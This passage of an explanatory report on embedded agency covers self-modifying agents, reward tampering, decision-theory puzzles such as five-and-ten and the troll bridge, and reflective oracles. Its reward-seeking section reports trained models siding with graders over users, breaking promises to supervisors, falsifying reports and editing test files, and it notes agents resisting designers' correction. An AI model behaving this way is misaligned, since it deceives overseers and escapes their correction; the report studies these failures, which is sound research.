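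\text{realistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here u_t is the present utility function and π is the policy the agent is now evaluating. The action installs u_{t+1} as the next utility function and π_{t+1} as the next policy. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less.

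- A hedonistic agent scores the future with the goals it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present goal and assumes that its policy will stay the same.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present goal and takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

Suppose the chess program has ten games left and a win is worth 1. If it keeps trying, it will win six. If it installs the new goal, every move will seem equally good, and it will win none. Ignoring discounting, the three agents value the options like this:

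| Agent | Keep the goal | Install "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Install |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keep |

Installing the new goal means six fewer wins by the original goal. The hedonistic agent chooses to install it anyway, because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent can install it by accident, because it sees no difference between the options and any small bonus for installing the goal would be enough to make it do so. The delivery robot that sold its battery was ignorant in this sense, because it scored the future by its real goal but assumed that it would go on making deliveries. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant.

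They prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, no self-modification changes the value of a policy. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original goal in the situations it actually reaches.

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since the realistic value function is by definition the original utility the agent can actually expect. The more useful part of the theorem is that a realistic agent stays safe however it breaks ties between equally good options. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents.

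The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the inputs. A realistic chess program whose utility is the reward it receives would not change its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. A Gödel machine is a proposed agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that this rule wouldn't stop it from using the delusion box either.

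The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and how. A realistic value function doesn't help a robot that doesn't know a rock can damage its computer.

Even when everything works, designers may not like the result. If they gave the agent the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goal to change as it learned more about what people want, it may prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility.

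### When the agent makes small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that is only nearly that good. It may choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too steeply. Only the first kind of error can grow over time.

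For example, suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step and discounts by γ = 0.9, so its whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Its choices are allowed to fall short of the best by up to 0.01 in total discounted value. Suppose it rewrites itself into a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful for ever. Seen from the first step, everything after step 66 is worth at most 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01, so the rewrite is within the permitted error. But from step 67 on, the agent loses everything it could have earned. An agent that kept a program that was always within 0.01 of the best would never lose this much.

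In general, if the permitted error is ε, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a factor of γ. The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that the agent could lose. The table compares the bounds for three kinds of error, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in each case. For the utility function, this means an error of up to 0.01 in the score of each step. For beliefs, it means that the probability of any set of next percepts is wrong by up to 0.01.

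| Source of error | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Errors in an agent's knowledge can do more harm at first, but they don't compound. An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge never chooses a successor it considers worse, so each version is as good as the last.

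These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will decline this fast. They assume that:

- the agent can make any change to itself at any step;
- the change has no direct effect on the environment or on utility;
- the agent discounts exponentially and runs for ever;
- nobody outside corrects it.

They also keep the dualistic set-up and treat self-modification as a special kind of action, because it isn't clear which of a fully embedded agent's actions would count as self-modification.

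The agent's objective already includes the discounting, and by that objective it never loses more than 0.01. The decline matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Discounting less steeply delays the decline. With γ = 0.99, the same error of 0.01 takes more than 900 steps to cause a total loss.

### Whisky and gold

In the whisky-and-gold gridworld, drinking the whisky makes most of an agent's later moves random. Q-learning doesn't account for this effect on its own policy, which makes it what Everitt and colleagues call "ignorant".

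*AI Safety Gridworlds* compares two versions of Rainbow, a deep-learning agent of the time, that differ only in their learning rule. The agents lose 1 point per step, and an episode ends when they reach the gold or after 100 steps. Until they drink the whisky, they move at random 20 per cent of the time. Training lasted a million steps. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and scored lower, while the Sarsa version learned to walk around it. The paper shows the scores as learning curves, without final figures.

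The failure was easy to remove. Rainbow normally learns from several consecutive steps of its own experience, and with three-step learning it soon avoided the whisky, because even three steps included enough of what really happened after drinking to correct it. The experimenters had to reduce the number of steps to one to get the pure off-policy behaviour.

Language models now do well on the original test. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, four models averaged between 43.81 and 47.87 points without training on the task, against an estimated maximum of about 45. Averages this high suggest that long drunken walks were rare, although they don't directly measure how often a model drank.

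The same kind of model can still fail when it has no way of knowing what the drink does. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) put the drink on the direct path to the goal and described it only as an item called W, worth 5 points. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both took it and ended with about 1 point. When the models could review their first three episodes and write themselves new instructions, both switched to the detour and scored 44. Seeing their low reward was enough to prompt the change, without any warning that W was dangerous.

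Experience can correct this mistake because the agent survives it and the mistake lowers its reward. An agent destroyed by an anvil gets no second episode in which to learn. In the tomato garden, wearing the bucket raises the agent's reward, so further training on reward gives it no reason to take the bucket off.

### Reward-seeking in trained language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using a grader, usually a program, to score the model's outputs. A model could learn to do the task well or to produce whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards good work.

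Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measure "reward-seeking", their term for how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, by changing those beliefs. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. Neither set of documents shows a model acting on these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes its grader rewards, the difference between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader over the users.

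Researchers tested four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all taken before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the results changed comparatively little across snapshots.

A second experiment, described in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only with that tool.

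| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late snapshot therefore broke its promise most often when it had learned that its developers demanded honesty. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

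The gap between the two copies is more informative than the percentages. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same snapshot did before reading the documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. The evidence is also limited to a single training run and mostly to short programming tasks.

These results show that a model's beliefs about the grader can override the wishes of users and developers, but not that the model values its reward signal for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model might care about the world and, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, protect its present goal from its trainers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible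 as caring about reward itself.

The promise test also offers no delusion box, since the model can please the grader by finishing the task but can't set its own score. Two other models in the study came closer to setting their own scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. In one coding-style test, the grader's average advantage over the other authorities rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Learning to tamper with the source of their reward had made both models more responsive to graders in general, though their training had rewarded the tampering directly.

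## Why is it hard for an agent to include itself in its own model?

The delivery robot would have kept its battery if its model had included the robot. But an agent that models itself faces two new problems. It can become certain of what it will do, which may leave it unable to compare its options sensibly. It is also smaller than the world that contains it, so it usually can't hold a true model of that world, and standard guarantees about learning no longer apply. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but each involves a trade-off.

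### Dividing zero by zero

An agent inside its own model can't treat its actions as free inputs and has to predict them like any other event. A natural way to score an action is then to ask what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken it. For an action A and an outcome B, this is the conditional probability

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\ \text{and}\ A)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose a robot has worked out from its own code that it will turn left at the next junction. The probability that it turns right is 0, and so is the probability that it turns right and arrives on time. Its chance of arriving on time if it turns right is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, so the robot can't tell whether turning right would be better or worse.

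Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, observe that calculating expected utility is no longer straightforward once we drop the dualistic view, which treats the agent as separate from its environment. The problem is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian that knows its own code and the code's input therefore also knows its own action.

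### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could avoid the division by reasoning with proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong in about the easiest choice there is, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their example has two short programs, each with access to the other's source code:

- **The world:** if the agent takes 10, pay 10. If the agent takes 5, pay 5.
- **The agent:** spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take 5. Otherwise, take 10.

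If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5 instead of the 10.

In logic, the conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the conditional is true whatever B is. So if the agent takes the 5, the statement "if I take 10, I get 0" is true.

The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is

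$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the claim is true for every P.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it will take the 5.
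2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent hasn't taken the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own logic can follow this argument, so it can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Every step is valid and P is true, but P is true only because the agent rejects the 10, and the agent rejects the 10 only because it has proved P. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent finds the proof by searching for a long time.

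They admit that the agent's program is slightly rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer program would search for any proof about what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. In the original world, this agent takes the 10, because the proof of the true payoffs is very short. But if we replace the world with a program that pays the same amounts in a more complicated way, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

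People easily choose $10 over $5, even when they know in advance that they will. They might imagine that they would have to be blind to take the $5, an odd prediction that still leads them to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think people do something here that nobody yet understands.

### Doubt and exploration

No agent should be completely certain of its own choice, since even one that knows its code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. A little doubt removes the division by zero, because every action then has some probability, but it doesn't make the resulting estimates sensible.

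Suppose an agent must choose between a left road worth 5 and a right road worth 10. The agent is almost certain it will go left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then it would probably crash, which is worth −100. Its expected value for going right is therefore close to −100, so it goes left. This estimate is accurate for the rare cases in which the agent does go right, but it doesn't cover what would happen if an undamaged agent chose that road.

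*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a more principled kind of doubt for agents that haven't had time to work out everything their beliefs imply. Its algorithm sets probabilities like prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. The one requirement is roughly that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits.

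Because it meets this condition, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular late digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method can predict those digits. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without running into paradox. But it uses computing power wastefully and has only poor bounds on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that it isn't a method for making decisions.

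*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how an agent can go wrong when it predicts the results of its own actions with a logical inductor, which takes its forecasts from prices in a market of traders. Suppose the agent must choose between a payoff of 5 and a payoff of 10, and a single trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets that taking the 10 would pay nothing, and its bets are void unless the agent takes the 10. The resulting price makes the 10 look worthless, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bets next time. The agent can go on taking the 5 for ever, because it never tests its forecast about taking the 10.

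Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on these problems, replied that a modified algorithm would get this case right by giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved. But the five-and-ten problem represents harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to learn from experience.

Garrabrant proposes forcing that experience by having the agent take an action whenever it gives that action a probability below some small number ε, such as 1 per cent. The trader's bets then count occasionally, so it loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a fraction ε of cases.

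One cost is familiar from the anvil problem: some actions are disastrous even once.

A less obvious problem is that taking an action at random can have different consequences from taking it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. An unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose normal policy was to steal.

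In Garrabrant's numerical version, the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability it assigned to taking the 5. That probability is already fixed whenever the agent explores, so taking the 10 always looks better by 5. With an exploration rate ε of 1 per cent, the agent eventually takes the 10 almost every time and earns about 11 per round. An agent that almost always took the 5 would earn about 104.

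### The troll bridge

Eisenstat's troll bridge problem challenges exploration more directly. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the version aimed at exploration, the agent crosses for a bad reason if it is crossing at random to explore, or if its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove contradictions. If the agent crosses because it expects crossing to be worthwhile, the troll does nothing.

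It seems that the agent should just cross. But suppose that it gives probability 1 to anything it has proved, and let X be the statement "if I cross this time, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose X is provable. I will then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I won't cross by choice.
2. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring or my logic must be inconsistent. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
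3. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so it never crosses by choice. It would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it sees no chance of crossing safely and getting the large gain. An agent that learns by logical induction might cross for a long time, earning 10 points each time, and then stop when it discovers the proof.

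Not crossing the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but it looks like a plain mistake for an agent that reasons with probabilities. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration gives the agent evidence that corrects its error. Exploration doesn't help at the bridge, because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion and the successful crossings aren't evidence against a proof.

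The problem affects only agents that reason logically about themselves. As Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), an ordinary reinforcement learner that starts by assigning a high value to crossing will keep crossing, and each success will confirm that value. Demski considers several solutions for logical reasoners.

The agent could remain slightly uncertain about statements it has proved. This can block the argument, but the agent then passes up free money whenever someone offers a bet on one of those statements.

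The agent could also use causal decision theory instead of evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theory scores an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory scores an action by what it brings about, and this score doesn't have to fall just because the agent has proved X, so the agent can cross. However, Demski argues that a clever bettor can guarantee a profit from any agent whose causal and evidential scores differ. Demski proposes making the scores agree in situations that really arise and letting them differ in hypothetical ones, such as step 1 of the argument, but the essay doesn't construct a decision theory that does this.

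### A world too big to model

An embedded agent would still have trouble modelling its world even if it had no trouble choosing. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2^n states. A world that contains the agent and one more bit can be in 2^(n+1) states, so the agent can't have a separate internal state for every state of the world.

An agent can still describe itself. The two programs in the five-and-ten problem can each refer to the other's full source code. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent could even know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions of its universe. But it would lack the computing power to work out what they imply. Bayesian learning requires that step, because to update a hypothesis, the agent has to know how probable the hypothesis made the latest percept. It can therefore use only hypotheses it can compute. The real world, which includes the agent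 doing this computing, is normally not among them, so the grain of truth condition fails.

The bound on prediction loss survives in a weaker form. The agent's total loss is at most log(1/w) greater than that of any hypothesis with initial weight w, even if every hypothesis is false. The agent will therefore predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. Much else lapses:

- Its beliefs may never settle.
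- Events that it considers 90 per cent likely may happen much less often.
- It may badly misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes.

The known optimality results for AIXI's actions also assume that the true world is in its hypothesis class.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in front of an observer who allows only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The observer starts with equal weight on each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After H heads and T tails,

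$$\log\frac{P(0.6)}{P(0.4)}=(H-T)\,\log 1.5$$

Because the coin is fair, H − T is equally likely to go up or down by 1 at each toss. It is therefore a symmetric random walk, which is certain to reach every possible lead for heads and every possible lead for tails infinitely often. A lead of 12 is enough to make the observer more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis, so the observer will alternate forever between being nearly certain of 0.6 and nearly certain of 0.4.

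| Tosses | Typical lead for one side | Odds at that lead | Chance that the observer is over 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10^176 to 1 | 99% |

More data make the observer more confident, though both hypotheses are still false. The surviving guarantee holds throughout, since the observer's total prediction loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But the observer can still lose money. Suppose someone sells tickets before each toss for 0.55 that pay 1 if the buyer names the right side. An observer who is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 0.6 values a heads ticket at about 0.6 and buys it, while one who is nearly certain that the chance is 0.4 buys tails. Every ticket is worth 0.5, so the observer can expect to lose about 480 over 10,000 tosses.

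*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) proves a similar result for hypotheses that each cover a range of biases, such as any chance of heads above 0.6 or any below 0.4. After enough tosses, the observer is almost sure to be nearly certain of one hypothesis, and it is equally likely to be either. Autzen considers this a flaw in Bayesian inference, because an observer with two equally wrong hypotheses should end up undecided.

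The example depends on an exact tie. If one hypothesis is even slightly closer to the truth, the observer's beliefs settle on it. An observer who considered only 0.4 and 0.65 would settle on 0.4, which is wrong but stable. Exact ties are rare in practice, so the coin alone is weak evidence that real agents will swing between beliefs.

Agents that act can swing without a tie, because their actions determine which data they see. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study agents that use Thompson sampling. At each step, such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. One of their illustrations is a firm that has two theories of demand and has to choose between a high price and a low price. Suppose the two theories predict these average revenues:

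| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 4 |
| Case 1, theory A | 8 | 5 |
| Case 1, theory B | 4 | 7 |
| Case 2, theory A | 5 | 3 |
| Case 2, theory B | 3 | 4 |

In case 1, each theory predicts earnings that are too high for the price it recommends. When the firm believes A, it charges the high price and earns about 5, which is closer to B's prediction of 4 than to A's prediction of 8. The firm then switches to B, charges the low price and earns about 4, which is closer to A's prediction, so it switches back to A and the cycle repeats for ever.

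In case 2, each theory is right about the price it recommends and wrong about the other. Which theory the firm eventually settles on depends partly on chance. If it settles on B, it charges the low price from then on and loses 1 per period. Like the trader who bet against taking the 10, the firm is wrong about an action it no longer takes.

Both kinds of loss grow in proportion to time. Dai and colleagues expect that an agent with more hypotheses is less likely to keep swinging among all of them and more likely to settle on one or a few, which may be the wrong ones.

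### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

A logical inductor would avoid the coin observer's mistake. Suppose we replace the tosses with the binary digits of π and assume that no efficient method can predict them. If the market price of "the next digit is 1" kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and make unlimited profits. The price therefore has to approach 0.5, even if no trader has a complete theory of the digits.

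Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets each hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a simple form of it. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An imaginary adversary can pick any distribution in the set at each step, and the agent values an action by its worst case. The agent aims to do nearly as well as someone who knew which hypothesis was true but not what the adversary would pick.

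The observer could use the hypothesis "on each toss, the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6". This is true of a fair coin, so the observer's hypotheses again contain a grain of truth. In the worst case, a ticket for either side is worth 0.4, so the observer refuses to pay 0.55 and stops losing money.

The caution that keeps the observer safe would also make it refuse a ticket at 0.45, although buying one would gain 0.05 on average. Appel and Kosoy note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that a learner that does well under every hypothesis in its class will earn roughly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. The observer could therefore learn to buy tickets at 0.45, but only if its class also contained a true hypothesis that was precise enough, such as "between 0.48 and 0.52".

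Computing power is a further limit. Kosoy and Pathak describe an efficient learning algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. The algorithm's total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

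Partial hypotheses also don't fully solve the problem of agents learning about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may have to be more complicated than anything in it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to lie outside it, which would make Alice's assumption about Bob false. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learners is still an open problem, despite some progress with reflective oracles, which let programs answer questions about one another without paradox.

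## Which formal theories place the agent inside the world, and what do they prove?

An agent that predicts itself needs a hypothesis class that includes the agent itself. Four theories that build on AIXI try to provide one, and they differ in how much of the agent they treat as part of the world.

| Theory | What it moves into the world | Main result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | The agent's actions | A corrected version learns every deterministic environment | Random environments |
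| Reflective AIXI | Agents as powerful as itself | The agent belongs to its own hypothesis class | Limits on computing power |
| Self-AIXI | The agent's future behaviour | The agent eventually does as well as AIXI, under a disputed assumption | A case where the assumption holds |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The agent's code, memory and computation | A definition of the best agent | A way to find that agent |

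Most of the useful theorems rely on reflective oracles. Of the four theories, space-time embedded intelligence goes furthest in removing the separation between agent and world. It proves the least, but it is the only one that limits the agent's computing power.

### Actions as evidence

AIXI takes its actions as inputs and predicts only its percepts. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each of its hypotheses generates both, so each includes a theory of what the agent will do. Before acting, the agent works out how likely each hypothesis would be if it took action a after history h:

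$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h,a)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(h,a)}$$

Here w(ν) is the initial weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(h, a) is the probability that ν gives to the history followed by the action. In AIXI, the weight of a hypothesis depends only on how well it predicted the percepts, while in Joint AIXI it also depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the actions, including the one the agent is considering now.

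Suppose a robot finds a closed box and would lose 6 points by opening it. It considers two worlds equally likely. In one, its designers put a prize worth 10 points in the box and wrote a program that opens boxes 90 per cent of the time. In the other, they left the box empty and wrote a program that opens boxes 10 per cent of the time.

| Agent | Chance that the box is full, if the agent opens it | Value of opening it |
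|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 50% | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Joint AIXI | 90% | 9 − 6 = 3 |

AIXI leaves the box alone. Joint AIXI opens it because doing so is evidence that the designers put a prize inside, even though opening the box can't cause the prize to be there. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory. When it plans several steps ahead, it predicts each percept using the actions up to that point, but not those it intends to take afterwards.

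### A world that echoes the action

Predicting both actions and percepts can make the world harder to learn than predicting percepts alone. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

AIXI has no trouble here. If a 20-bit program describes the echo, AIXI assigns the whole sequence of rewards so far a probability of at least about one in a million, however long the sequence is. That probability is the product of its forecasts for each reward, so it can stay above that bound only if the forecasts approach certainty.

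Joint AIXI has no such floor. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions,

$$\xi^U(a_1\ldots a_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)\to 0$$

The left side is the combined probability that joint AIXI gives to receiving rewards a₁ to a_t after taking actions a₁ to a_t. For example, if joint AIXI repeatedly gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9, the combined probability drops below 1 per cent after 44 such forecasts and keeps falling.

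The proof uses a theorem about prediction that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011. Their construction uses the predictor's forecasts to choose each free bit, here the action, so that the forecast of the copy that follows is uncertain. No program can generate the resulting sequence. If the agent instead chose 1 every time, the sequence would be computable and joint AIXI would learn to predict it.

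Wyeth and Hutter consider such hostile sequences because the usual guarantees require a grain of truth, and joint AIXI chooses its actions using an arg max that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence itself.

A small correction, normalisation, removes the failure. Like AIXI, joint AIXI uses semimeasures, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their total. Joint AIXI's forecasts then converge to the truth in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

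Together, the two theorems show why Joint AIXI's forecast fails in the echo environment. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one. The missing 0.199 is in effect the probability that the sequence ends. Normalisation raises the forecast for the correct reward to 0.8/0.801, about 0.999. The normalised forecast can approach 1 only if the wrong reward's share becomes negligible, so the original forecast must fail because of the missing probability. Joint AIXI learns that the reward won't differ from the action, but it never stops expecting that the sequence might end.

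Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that keeps hypotheses about both actions and percepts but weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every percept sequence at least as much probability as AIXI or joint AIXI does, so it learns the echo without normalisation.

For joint AIXI, it remains open whether normalisation also works in random environments, how fast the agent learns, and whether its actual choices would be good.

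### Why AIXI is too hard for its own hypotheses

Reflective AIXI does not need to treat the agent's actions as hostile, because the agent and its hypotheses are at the same level of computational difficulty.

AIXI's forecasts are incomputable, and choosing an action from them is harder still. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that calculates both values more and more precisely may keep switching forever which one it ranks higher. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce guesses that are sure to settle on AIXI's choices. The guesses mentioned at the start of this report are therefore sure to settle only for a version of AIXI that may choose actions slightly worse than the best.

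Making the hypotheses more powerful doesn't help by itself. If every candidate world could consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can, then averaging over those worlds would take a still stronger oracle, and the agent would again fall outside its own hypothesis class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that this happens with every oracle whose answers are fixed. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider it a fundamental flaw that AIXI's environments can't contain systems as powerful as the agent, since the real world does.

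### An oracle that may toss a coin

A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) describes how agents that use it can treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment.

A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p. It asks whether T is more likely than p to output 1 on that input. T may itself use random numbers and consult the same oracle. For each program and input, there is a value q such that

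$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q\end{cases}$$

If T always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, q is the probability that it outputs 1. If p equals q, the oracle may answer either way at random.

A program can ask an oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 if the answer were always yes, and always output 1 if it were always no. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. That probability equals the threshold in the question, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

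Programs can use such an oracle to work out a probability by halving the range with each question, so ten questions give it to within about 0.001. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs. Every hypothesis therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1, so the gap found in joint AIXI can't arise.

The agent can use the oracle to choose as well as predict. If the values of two actions lie between 0 and 1, it can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

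$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})\bigr)$$

and use a threshold of 1/2. The oracle's answer identifies the better action. If the two are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either choice is fine. The best policy is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle, just like the worlds it reasons about.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting class contains every computable strategy, as well as strategies that are optimal for an agent with beliefs over the class. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two such agents that care almost entirely about the present round end up choosing heads or tails nearly at random, without needing to start with a rule to randomise.

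They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can therefore approximate the agent's behaviour increasingly well, although we can't tell how close each approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a stronger result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself, and they call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

### What reflective oracles leave out

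There is no canonical reflective oracle. If a program runs forever without any output, one oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with probability 0.3, and another may use 0.8. Some reflective oracles aren't limit-computable. The results about several agents assume that all of them use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this assumption for real people or machines. It is easier to defend for one agent predicting itself, because the agent can use one oracle for all its beliefs. The agent can still learn about a world that doesn't use the oracle, as long as that world is in its hypothesis class.

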